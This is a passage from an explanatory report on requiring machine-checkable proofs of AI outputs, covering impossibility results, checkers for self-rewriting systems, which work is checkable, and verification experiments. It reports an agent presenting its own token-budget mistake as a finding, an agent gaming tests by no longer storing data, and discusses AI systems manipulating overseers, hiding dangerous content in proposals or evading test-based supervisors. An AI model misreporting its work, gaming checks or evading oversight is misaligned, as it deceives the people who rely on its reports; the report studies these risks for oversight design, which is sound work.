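Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. Their main example is deciding whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the AI system, called A, always finishes and always gives the same answer to the same question. They construct a program that runs A on the program's own code. The program loops forever if A answers "well-behaved" and stops at once otherwise.

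If A labeled this program well-behaved, the program would loop and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so the program always stops and is well-behaved. People who trust A can conclude from this argument that the program stops, but A can't give the correct answer.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may never finish. In that proof, the program receives another program, P, and a record of A's run on P. It first checks that the record is valid, which takes limited time. If the record ends with "well-behaved", the program runs P on the same input and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops. If A had any chance of outputting "well-behaved" for this program, a record of that run would exist. Given its own code and that record, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

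#### What trust adds

Without trusting A, people can prove only that the program stops if A is accurate, and A could prove that too. People who trust A can add the premise that it is accurate and conclude that the program stops. That conclusion may be false if A is inaccurate, because A might then call the program well-behaved and make it loop. The human solution is therefore only as reliable as the evidence that A is accurate.

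The argument doesn't require a human, since a second AI system that trusted A could solve the same problem. A program that waited for Alice's verdict and did the opposite would defeat her in the same way, though other people could predict what it would do. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is generally superior. Training A to recognise the troublesome program doesn't remove the limitation, because it produces a new system with its own troublesome program.

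Similar results hold for planning and for finding paths through networks. To find out whether a path exists, a system may need almost as many steps as the network has points, even though people who trust the system have a very short proof that there is no path. Even if a system's stated probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.25, it still has to abstain on some program that stops with a probability of at least 99%.

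The theorem doesn't measure how much capability is lost by requiring certificates, because the AI system doesn't have to supply any. A program designed to defeat the system does so whether or not the system must supply a certificate. The requirement reduces coverage further only for programs designed to defeat the checker, since an unrestricted system can work out that those programs are safe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

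### Can a general AI system stay certified?

A stronger conclusion, also put forward in 2026, is that an AI system can't be both general and persistently certifiable as safe. The argument treats an AI system as a program that rewrites itself again and again, and assumes the following:

- A general system can carry out any computation and rewrite itself in any way that a program could.
- The rewriting procedure turns at least one safe version into an unsafe one.
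- The certifier must give the right verdict for every possible version, including versions that never occur.

Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can always determine whether the next rewrite will preserve safety. On this argument, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can remain certified, and such a system is narrow, not general.

The theorem is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow. An algorithm that fails on some possible versions may still succeed on all the versions that a particular system goes through. For example, a programming language could have every ordinary feature but no instruction to open the safe. A system confined to this language can carry out any computation and keep changing forever, and one short proof shows that none of its versions can open the safe.

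For more demanding requirements, developers can place a fixed checker outside the part of the system that changes. Each new version runs only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. If the first version meets it and the checker is sound, every later version does too. Some good updates have no proof and would be rejected, but the system never has to stop changing. The theorem doesn't apply because the rewriting procedure no longer turns safe versions into unsafe ones. In the argument itself, restricting the rewriting avoids the theorem but sacrifices some self-improvement, and the word "general" applies only to systems without such restrictions. The conclusion therefore depends largely on that definition.

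A checker can be less capable than the system it supervises, because it only has to follow a proof that the system supplies. The 300-line Metamath verifier, for example, can check proofs far beyond anything it could find. The argument's claim that a supervisor must be at least as capable as the system, and so can't be certified either, may be true of a supervisor that has to predict behaviour unaided, but not of a checker. The argument also shows that a system can evade any supervisor that observes its behaviour on only finitely many inputs. This is a good reason not to rely on tests, but a proof about code can cover every input.

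*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more limited conclusion. It shows that no gate can accept every update that improves an AI system and reject all others. The counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate can still find an improvement in any finite list that contains one, if it judges updates by a score it can compute in limited time. But Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while true performance falls. They checked their main theorems in Lean.

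#### Replacing the checker

The limit does apply when an AI system proposes a stronger checker. The old checker may be able to confirm that a faster program accepts exactly the same proofs. But if the new checker also accepts proofs that use an additional axiom, the old checker would need a proof that everything the new one accepts is true before it could approve it as sound. Such a proof would also show that the old proof system is free of contradictions, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

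People would have to decide for themselves whether to trust the new axiom, however capable the AI system was. Under a strict rule, they could never accept the stronger checker and would lose any result that needs the axiom. For ordinary software this loss is probably very small, since none of the 1,325 VeriContest theorems needed more than Lean's three standard axioms.

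## Which kinds of work lose the most?

Programming and mathematics are unusually easy to check. People also ask AI systems for advice, drafts, designs and predictions, and under a strict rule most of this work would probably drop out. Four obstacles explain why:

- Nobody has agreed on what a good result is.
- The result depends on facts that a machine can't observe.
- The right answer becomes known only later.
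- Somebody has to run an experiment to find out.

A program can still check part of the work in each case, but usually not the part that matters most to the user.

### Work without an agreed specification

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested AI models on its own employees' work, including designing a graphic (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it produced a graph cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

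A program could check, for example, that every value plotted in such a graph matches the data, that no labels overlap and that the colours come from Epoch's palette, but a cluttered graph could pass all these checks. A limit on the number of labels would exclude some cluttered graphs, but also good ones that need many labels. Nobody has a formula for how much a reader can take in at a glance, so the designer relied on judgment.

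Writing and strategy have the same problem. A program can check whether every quotation in an essay appears in its source, but not whether the essay is worth reading. It can check whether the figures in a business plan add up, but not whether the company should enter the market.

### Facts that a machine can't observe

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. American homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale.

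A program can check the agent's answer if it has the dates. For a sale in January 2027, the five years start in January 2022. If Anna lived there from then until August 2024, she has 31 months and needs only 24. The agent correctly concluded that she would meet the residence requirement on either date.

But the checker can't verify Anna's dates. An electricity bill shows that somebody used power in the condo, but it doesn't prove that the condo was her home. If she has a date wrong, the agent's calculation will still pass and the advice may be false.

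The agent also failed to mention that Anna would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. No check of its calculation would catch this omission. Anna had asked only about two dates, so the answer would have met a specification based on her question.

Medical diagnosis depends even more on facts outside the computer. A program can check that a dose is below the limit for the patient's recorded weight and that the drug doesn't interact with others on the patient's list. It can't check whether the patient takes the drugs on the list, or whether the doctor who examined the patient missed something.

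### Answers known only later

Suppose an AI system forecasts a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March. By April anyone can see what happened, but the forecast is no longer useful. Before the decision, a program can check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other. If the system also gives a 60% chance of no change and a 20% chance of a rise, the total is 110%, so at least one figure must be wrong.

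A program can also check the system's record. If the system has given a 30% chance to 200 earlier events, about 60 of them should have happened. If the events were independent, the number would usually fall between 47 and 73, so a count of 90 would show that the 30% forecasts were too low.

A good record is only weak evidence for a particular forecast. Relying on it means assuming that the future will resemble the past, which is least reliable for the unusual events that people most want to predict. A good record also doesn't show that the system used the available information. If central banks cut rates at 30% of their meetings, a system that always answered "30%" would have an excellent record when judged by how closely its probabilities match the frequency of cuts.

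### Results that need an experiment

OpenAI used GPT-6.2 to design shapes for proteins meant to attach to particular targets. A laboratory then tested 322 proteins, and 35 attached, according to Linford's *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (2026).

Before the experiment, a program can check that a protein design uses only the standard amino acids and doesn't match a known toxin. Other programs can predict how the protein will fold and bind, but their predictions are not proofs. A proof would need a model of how the molecules interact, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection to proofs about DNA applies here.

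If the laboratory test counts as the check, the loss is mostly overhead, because the laboratory has to test about nine proteins for each one that works. But the laboratory has to make a protein before testing it, so the AI system's output has a physical effect before it is checked. A rule that allowed no unchecked output into the world would therefore prevent the test itself. The rule would need an exception for laboratories, and safety would then depend on how well they contain what they make.

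Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes clinical trials, which often last years.

### What share of work is checkable?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, pointed out in 2025 that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. He proposed a "verifier's law", which NOTA6 (2026) summarises in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how checkable the task is. A task is easy to check if it meets five conditions:

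1. There is an objectively right answer.
2. Checking one answer takes seconds.
3. Many answers can be checked at once.
4. The result of the check closely matches the real quality.
5. The check can rank answers, not only accept or reject them.

Some work takes longer to check than to do. Confirming every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a scientific hypothesis can take years. People can sometimes make a task easier to check by preparing something to check it against, such as an answer key or a set of tests.

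Wei's idea of checking is much broader than the rule's. One of his examples is a product like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but anyone can try in a few clicks. Those clicks don't show that the program is secure or will work tomorrow. Wei's argument is also about training, and he doesn't estimate how much work is checkable.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) come closer to a measurement in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. They had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash sort through all 17,951 tasks in O\*NET, a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. The model first set aside the 40.7% that need a human body, such as laying floors, then rated the remaining 10,640 on eight scales from 1 to 10. On the scale for how well a task's result can be checked, 1 means that even rare experts disagree about the result, and 10 means that a program can check it with certainty.

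The average rating for checking was 4.5, and three quarters of the tasks scored 6 or less. This suggests that fully automatic checks are uncommon in office work, but it doesn't give the share of tasks that a machine could check:

- A language model supplied the ratings. The researchers name validation by human experts as a next step.
- The instructions took into account AI judges and grading rubrics, which can help in training but are not sound checkers.
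- The ratings allow for methods that may arrive within five years.
- Each task counts equally, however much time people spend on it or however much it is worth.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink combined all eight scales into an index of how easily AI could learn each job through trial and error. Data entry, proofreading and payroll work scored near the top. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists scored low relative to how useful language models are in their work, because success is often subjective, feedback comes late, or a computer can't simulate the setting. Gas plant operators and railroad conductors scored higher than earlier studies of AI and jobs would suggest, because instruments quickly show whether their decisions worked.

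Other research on AI and jobs mostly measures things other than whether a machine can check the work. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviews 19 major studies, whose measures include how exposed jobs are to AI, how far AI could automate or assist them, and how much people already use it. A job can score high on any of these even if a machine can't check its results. None of this research supports a sound estimate of what share of tasks, or of AI use, is machine-checkable.

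### When experts grade the same work

Even in programming, code that scores well on an automatic check can still need a lot of work. For its *Research Update* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed 38% of the time on tests that the projects' developers had written and that it couldn't see.

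METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand, including four that had passed the tests. None could be merged into the project without substantial further work. They estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time the developers had needed for a typical task. The table shows what was wrong with them. The last column is a judgement and not part of METR's study.

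| Fault | Solutions (of 4) | Could a program have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tests of the new code | 4 | Partly, by measuring which lines the tests run |
| Missing or poor documentation | 3 | Partly, by checking that it exists |
| Formatting or type errors | 3 | Yes |
| Code that is hard to read or maintain | 2 | Only crude signs, such as very long functions |
| Main function missing or wrong | 1 | Yes, with a faithful specification |

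Stricter automatic checks would therefore have closed only part of the gap. The two projects are large and have unusually high standards, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere.

A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, followed in March 2026. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. The patches were for SWE-bench Verified, the set of software problems that *SWE-Proof* also used. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted.

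The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, all of which had already been merged, so expert judgement is also an inconsistent check. METR adjusted for this by treating 68% as a full score, and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. In a small sample of patches that had failed the tests, the maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one of 27 problems, so the tests rarely blocked good work.

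These agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better.

#### Epoch's own work

Epoch's tests cover a wider range of work and newer models. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues point out that this still counts as failure, because Epoch would reject or revise work of that quality from a person.

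The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A program can easily count runs without an answer, but somebody has to realise that the count matters. By contrast, Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

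A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. This large difference in real work does not show up in Epoch's index of benchmark results, where the two roughly tie. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing expert graders with AI judges.

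#### Why the loss is smaller today than it will be

The rule reduces capability only on work that an AI system would otherwise have done well. AI systems still often fail at the kinds of work that are hardest to check, so the rule reduces capability less there.

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, graphic design and video. People compare each result with a paid professional's and judge whether a client would accept it. When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

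If a rule blocked every freelance project that AI systems complete successfully, the coverage loss would be 100%, but users would lose only about 16 projects in every 100. They would lose more from a 20% coverage loss in ordinary programming, where AI systems already solve nearly every problem in some benchmarks. But the number of successful freelance projects has grown sixfold, and if it keeps growing, the same rule will block more projects each year.

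### Would an AI that only proves theorems be useful?

The *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, is a thought experiment about an extreme version of the rule. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI system may only send a proof of it to a verifier. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if not. Its owners then destroy it with thermite, so people only ever see that one digit.

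The idea comes from an imagined conversation in which Alice keeps making an AI system safer and Bob keeps objecting:

1. Alice proposes an AI system that only answers questions. Bob replies that it could still acquire other goals and manipulate the people who read its answers.
2. Alice seals the system away and limits each answer to a few bits, for instance to say which of two plans is better. Bob replies that even one bit can steer people towards the worse plan.
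3. Alice allows only proofs of theorems that people have chosen. Bob agrees that this might be safe, since the system can't prove something false, but he now considers it useless.
4. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. In his own field, AI safety theory, most of the work is thinking of the right theorems, and researchers seldom know in advance exactly which one they need.
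5. Alice suggests that the system could propose theorems too. Bob replies that it could then hide something dangerous in what it proposes.

Each restriction makes the system safer by removing something that made it useful. But Bob's standard for usefulness is very high. He wants an AI system that could protect the world from other, more dangerous ones, and considers faster progress in mathematics too small a contribution.

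#### What one bit could have delivered in 2026

AI systems have now proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Bob's question about it is still fair. The oracle would have told mathematicians that the hypothesis is provable, but not why. Rubinstein and Holtz could not have drawn their explanations from the proof, because nobody could have read it.

The oracle would add very little for a theorem that people have already proved. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that Anthropic built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s.

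Software is different, because people often do know which theorem they want. A 1 from the oracle would have been enough to establish each theorem that Claude proved about the VeriContest programs, and to establish that Signal's existing code meets its specification. But an AI agent wrote that specification, and with only the oracle, people would have had to write it themselves. If a program had a bug, the oracle would output 0 and give no help in finding it.

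People could also get more than a yes or no by asking several questions. For example, mathematicians could have found OpenAI's bound of 7/8 on the real parts of the zeta function's zeros without knowing that number beforehand. They could have asked the oracle about 3/4 first, then about 7/8 if the answer was 0, then about 13/16 if the next answer was 1. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions reduce a range of 1/2 to about 1/2,000.

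A 0 is less trustworthy than a 1 because it may mean that the theorem is false, that the AI system couldn't find a proof, or that it had a proof and withheld it. A hostile system couldn't make people believe a false theorem, but it could influence them by choosing which true ones to prove.

#### Whether that is enough

Most real proposals are less strict than the oracle. They release the checked program as well as the verdict, so an AI system can repair bugs and write new software. This gives the system more influence, because it chooses everything the specification leaves open.

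Proof-only systems could clearly do valuable work by late 2026. Software that provably resists attack would remove many of the weaknesses that criminals and hostile AI systems rely on.

Bob's other objections have held up better. Verified software doesn't stop anyone from building an unrestricted AI system, and it doesn't protect people from persuasion or fraud. Choosing the right theorem is also still the hard part, as Claude's specifications for software repairs showed.

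Even when the choice of theorem is settled, experts may have to study its formal version. OpenAI's model has produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. They didn't need the written proof to do this, but a system that delivered only a 1 would still have needed people with their knowledge to judge what it had proved.

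### The likely loss in each domain

The table gives the estimated coverage loss. The judgements assume that a program must check everything that matters about an output before anyone may use it.

| Kind of work | Main obstacle | Likely coverage loss | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with a supplied specification | Features that the tools can't handle | 0% to 3% on one benchmark | Measured |
| Small software repairs from a bug report | Specifications that cover too little | 45% to 58% if unfaithful specifications are blocked | Measured, with AI judges |
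| New mathematical theorems | Unfinished formal proofs | About 32% in one release, probably temporary | Rough measurement |
| Mathematical explanations and conjectures | No specification, or no proof yet | Nearly all | Judgement |
| Image recognition | Proving that small changes don't matter | At least 18% to 59% on one test set, depending on the guarantee | Measured, but only for stability |
| Software agents | Policies that block useful actions | A few per cent to two thirds | Measured, but only for permissions |
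| Robots and other machines | An accurate model of the surroundings | Small where engineers have good models, otherwise large | Judgement |
| Writing, design and strategy | No agreed specification | Nearly all | Judgement |
| Diagnosis, legal and tax advice | Facts that a machine can't observe | Most advice, though calculations survive | Judgement |
| Forecasts | Answers known only later | Nearly all, unless a good record is enough | Judgement |
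| Protein design | Results that need an experiment | Nearly all, unless laboratory tests count as checks | Judgement |

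## How much of the loss can be recovered?

More computation can often recover tasks that an AI system loses because it can't find a certificate, but it doesn't help when nobody can write a specification, as with most advice, writing and design. For those tasks, developers can accept weaker evidence, demand proof of a single property, or have a person review whatever the checker can't. Each of these options gives up part of the guarantee. Checking can also add capability, because people can use far more AI work if they don't have to review all of it.

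### Trying again until something passes

With a sound checker, a failed attempt costs only computing time, because the checker discards it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 proved about 14% of the VeriContest programs on its first attempt. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p = 0.14, the chance that all k = 20 attempts fail is 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ predicts success on about 95% of the programs.

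Repeated attempts recover much less than they would if all problems were equally hard. GPT-5.5 proved 10.5% of 200 problems on its first attempt. If they were equally hard, it should have proved 67% of them within ten independent attempts, but it proved only 20.5%. Further attempts add nothing if a model always succeeds on some problems and never on the rest.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same effect with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small older model with an average success rate of 27% per attempt on a mathematics benchmark. The formula predicts that the model would solve 96% of the problems within ten attempts. Calculating from its measured success rate on each problem gives only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model, Gemma-7B, struggles with mostly the same problems, so switching between the two would help less than if they struggled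 with different ones.

Extra attempts help much less without a checker. With enough samples, Llama finds the right answer to 98% of these problems at least once, but a majority vote among the samples picks the right answer for only about 43%. According to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model may produce the correct solution to a hard problem in 1% of its samples or fewer. A sound and complete checker would identify such a solution even when a majority vote would miss it.

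#### Wrong outputs that pass

If the specification is weak, more attempts also find more wrong outputs that satisfy it. Suppose that every correct output passes the check and a wrong one passes with probability f. A single attempt then passes with probability s = p + f(1 − p). Iyengar shows that the chance of delivering a correct output within k attempts is

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ)

The factor p/s is the share of passing outputs that are correct, and more attempts cannot raise it. The table uses f = 5%.

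| Chance that one attempt is correct | Attempts | Correct output | Wrong output | No output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1 | 14% | 4% | 82% |
| 14% | 20 | 75% | 23% | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 1% | 20 | 12% | 59% | 29% |

On the harder task, 20 attempts deliver a wrong output almost five times as often as a correct one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that when accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models tested. The table's first row gives the same result, since one attempt gains an average of 0.14 from correct outputs and loses 10 × 0.043 = 0.43 from wrong ones. Developers therefore need a faithful specification before they rely heavily on retries.

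### Certifying informal reasoning

For questions without a formal specification, a language model can check the reasoning instead. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. One model rewrites an answer as a series of steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question. Other models judge the steps, and the system can try a limited number of times to repair those they reject.

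The table shows how the configuration the researchers call "strong" did on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and on two sets of mathematics problems. The last column compares correct certified answers with the solver's correct first answers.

| Test | First answers that were right | Attempts certified | Certified answers that were right | Net coverage loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 56.3% | 35.0% | 87.6% | 46% |
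| AIME-2025 | 48.9% | 21.1% | 94.7% | 59% |
| MATH-500 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 12% |

Certification cut wrong answers on GPQA from 44% of attempts to 4%. If a right answer earns 1 point, certification raises the total GPQA score when the penalty for a mistake is more than about 0.65 points. On MATH-500, where the solver was rarely wrong, the penalty would have to be almost 6 points. The AIME figures come from only 19 certified answers.

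The system used 8.5 times as many output tokens as a single answer, or 19 times as many tokens counting input as well. Majority voting did about as well on GPQA with the same number of output tokens. When the solver answered each question eight times and the researchers kept the 35% of questions with the most agreement, 82.9% of the answers were right. That differs from the result with certification by 4.8 points, which could easily be due to chance.

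Much of the coverage loss seems to come from failures in writing out the steps. In a diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, 52 of 88 completed problems never reached a judge because the system failed to put the answer into the required form. Better models or software might recover many of these. All the models were small and open-weight, so the results may not apply to the best current systems.

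The certificates are also much weaker than formal proofs. When another language model audited the 105 certified GPQA answers, it rejected the reasoning behind 25 correct answers. About half of the certificates relied on an assumption the system had added, such as a choice of units. Only 78% of the answers with these certificates were right, compared with 96% of the rest.

### Deleting doubtful claims

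Conformal factuality gives a statistical guarantee for ordinary text by removing the claims most likely to be false. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) sets out the method, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024:

1. A model answers some test questions. Software splits each answer into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. Somebody labels the claims true or false. For each answer, the developer records the highest confidence given to a false claim, or 0 if every claim is true.
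3. The developer sorts these n numbers from lowest to highest. If the permitted error rate is α, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. The software deletes every claim in a new answer whose confidence is not above the threshold.

Suppose nine test answers give the numbers 0, 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For an error rate of 20%, the threshold is the eighth number, 0.70. If a new answer has five claims with confidence 0.95, 0.88, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40, the first three remain. For an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the ninth number, 0.90, and only the first claim remains. In this example, halving the permitted error rate doubles the share of claims removed, from 40% to 80%.

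Mohri and Hashimoto reported that they could guarantee fully correct answers 80% to 90% of the time while keeping most of the original text. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) explains that the amount removed depends on how many claims are false and how well the confidence scores identify them. A better model therefore loses less text. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that later methods keep more by rewriting vague claims instead of deleting them.

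An empty answer contains no false claims, so the guarantee doesn't show that the remaining text is useful. The guarantee also holds only on average, over questions like those in the test set, so errors may be much more common on some topics than on others.

Deleting claims one at a time can also break an argument by removing a step that later steps depend on. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that avoids this by using a graph of which claims depend on which. But the method requires a correct graph, which is unavailable for many texts.

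How much can be recovered also depends on how claims are labeled. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts a claim as true only if an automatic verifier finds support for it. A true claim that the verifier can't confirm counts as an error, which raises the threshold and removes more text.

### Reducing what people must review

Weaker evidence can also help a person decide what to check. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models on six kinds of financial paperwork, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling account balances. It calculated how much of the output a person would have to review, starting with the items where the model's confidence was lowest, to keep the remaining errors within 1%. Ahuja set the cut-off for review on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

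| Setup | Output to review | Configurations within the error limit | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model does the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Model also cites sources and states its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Model then checks its own work as well | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

Citations and stated confidence halved the amount of review because they gave reviewers a way to choose what to check. They did not make the models more accurate. Average accuracy was 96.2% in the plain setup and 94.8% in the other two.

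The 100% figure overstates how much review some tasks need. Without stated confidence, Ahuja's method cannot identify which items to skip, so it requires a review of everything. But the models extracted every fund term correctly, so a firm could probably have checked only a sample of that work.

The 49% may be too optimistic for real documents. Four of the six tasks used artificial documents, which are cleaner than real ones. When the models summarised real filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right claims from wrong ones. The limit also failed in 3 of the 20 configurations, so a firm would have to test its own setup before reducing review. Citations offer limited protection because the automatic check confirms only that the quoted passage exists, not that it supports the claim.

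### When checking replaces review

A formal proof can remove the need to review a program or an argument line by line, so one person can direct more AI work than anyone could read. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed five long-running Claude agents on consumer subscriptions. In 37 days, the agents made 2,087 commits (recorded sets of changes) to a library of formal mathematics, an average of 56 a day. They also wrote a compiler and designed a small processor in that time.

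Hickey read none of the proofs. He decided what the agents should prove, ruled on major designs, and took irreversible steps, such as purchases and submissions, himself. He was engaged with the project for about 37 of the 117 hours measured. Over the whole mathematics project, 43% of the commits came during stretches of at least an hour without human input.

Reading the theorem statements was still a large job, so the agents also supplied simplified versions. Lean checked that each full theorem implied its simplified version. A person who reads only the simplified version may therefore underestimate what the agents proved but can't overestimate it.

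The project lists 256 errors that Lean and the agents caught, and no incorrect proof entered the library. Hickey concludes that the errors lie in statements and designs, but this is partly because Lean rejects faulty proofs before anyone can record them. Hickey had also classified only the first 78 errors and doesn't claim that any one type was the most common. Lean couldn't detect some mistakes, such as the agents' belief that two of their formal proofs were the first of their kind when others had already published equivalents.

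The experiment had no comparison group without proofs, so it doesn't measure how much checking added to capability. It also involved only one person, who had decades of relevant experience. Hickey tried to measure the resources verification took relative to other work, but he withdrew the ratio because it changed by a factor of 52 between runs. The processor was also only partly verified. In the first version submitted for manufacture, 32% of the memory elements came from designs that Lean had checked, and agents had written the rest directly.

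#### Faster code with the same guarantee

Checking can also recover quality. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built lean-zip, the Lean compression library mentioned earlier, with Claude Code. The work took about 660 sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). In The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean*, de Moura says that once the agents had proved that decompression restores the original data, Morrison told them to make the code faster without breaking the proofs.

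Lean rejects any change that breaks the guarantee until an agent repairs the proof, so nobody has to inspect each optimisation for lost data. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) contrasts this with a database that an agent made six times as fast by no longer storing the data properly, and which still passed all its tests.

Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust library took 5.77. Other libraries were faster still, and lean-zip used more memory. The main theorem covers only data below 1 GB, and it doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller than the original. A library that left every file unchanged would satisfy this condition, so the developers still need benchmarks for size and speed.

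Agents have also used proofs to optimise code at a much lower level. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (Gopinathan, 2026), agents wrote 1,053 lines of machine-level code for a simple counting game that programmers use as a speed contest. A Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints. The program ran at about 336 GB per second, compared with a human record of 224 GB per second. The two figures come from different processors, but the agents' program was also faster than the human one on the same machine.

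An agent told to optimise will exploit any gap in the specification. In *zk.golf*, Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen (2026) had AI systems optimise circuits that check claims in cryptography. If the specification required only that a circuit never accept a false claim, the optimal solution would be a circuit that rejects every claim. They therefore also require a proof that the circuit accepts every true claim. When a model tried a faulty optimisation, it couldn't find a proof and went back to a correct approach.

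The same process can reduce overhead by shortening proofs. In *UnderPar*, Chen (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to rewrite existing Lean proofs for at most $3 each. Across 60 proofs, this cut length by 74% and a measure of the computation Lean needs by 80%. Some of the improvement came from simple text edits that needed no AI model. These edits, kept only when Lean accepted the result and the score rose, raised the average score on 47 problems from 33.2 to 39.8.

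### Applying the rule to part of the work

Developers can let AI systems keep more tasks by requiring proof of only the property whose failure would be most dangerous. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, proved that any transaction its system accepts will be able to pay its fees. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, before AI agents were much help. The proof covers a model of the design, and the system's other properties still rely on ordinary testing and review.

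Developers can also require proofs for only the riskiest code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, attributes about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code. A Google team is building a tool that lets programmers state and prove the safety conditions for such code. In Android, about 4% of the Rust lines are in unsafe blocks, so the tool could remove much of the danger there with a small share of the work. The proofs would not show that the rest of the code does what users want.

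Having a person review blocked outputs can recover tasks that have no specification or certificate, provided the person can judge the output. In the earlier invented example, the AI system solves 80 of 100 tasks, and the checker accepts 68 of those 80 correct outputs. If the checker also blocks all 20 wrong outputs, a person has to review 32 outputs and can recover the 12 correct ones.

But 27 of the 68 accepted outputs have unfaithful specifications, and these never reach the reviewer. A person who reads the specifications, as Hickey does, could catch them.

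| Rule | What it recovers | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prove only the most dangerous property | Tasks with no complete specification | Every other kind of failure |
| Prove only the riskiest code | Most of the cost of proving a whole program | Faults in the remaining code |
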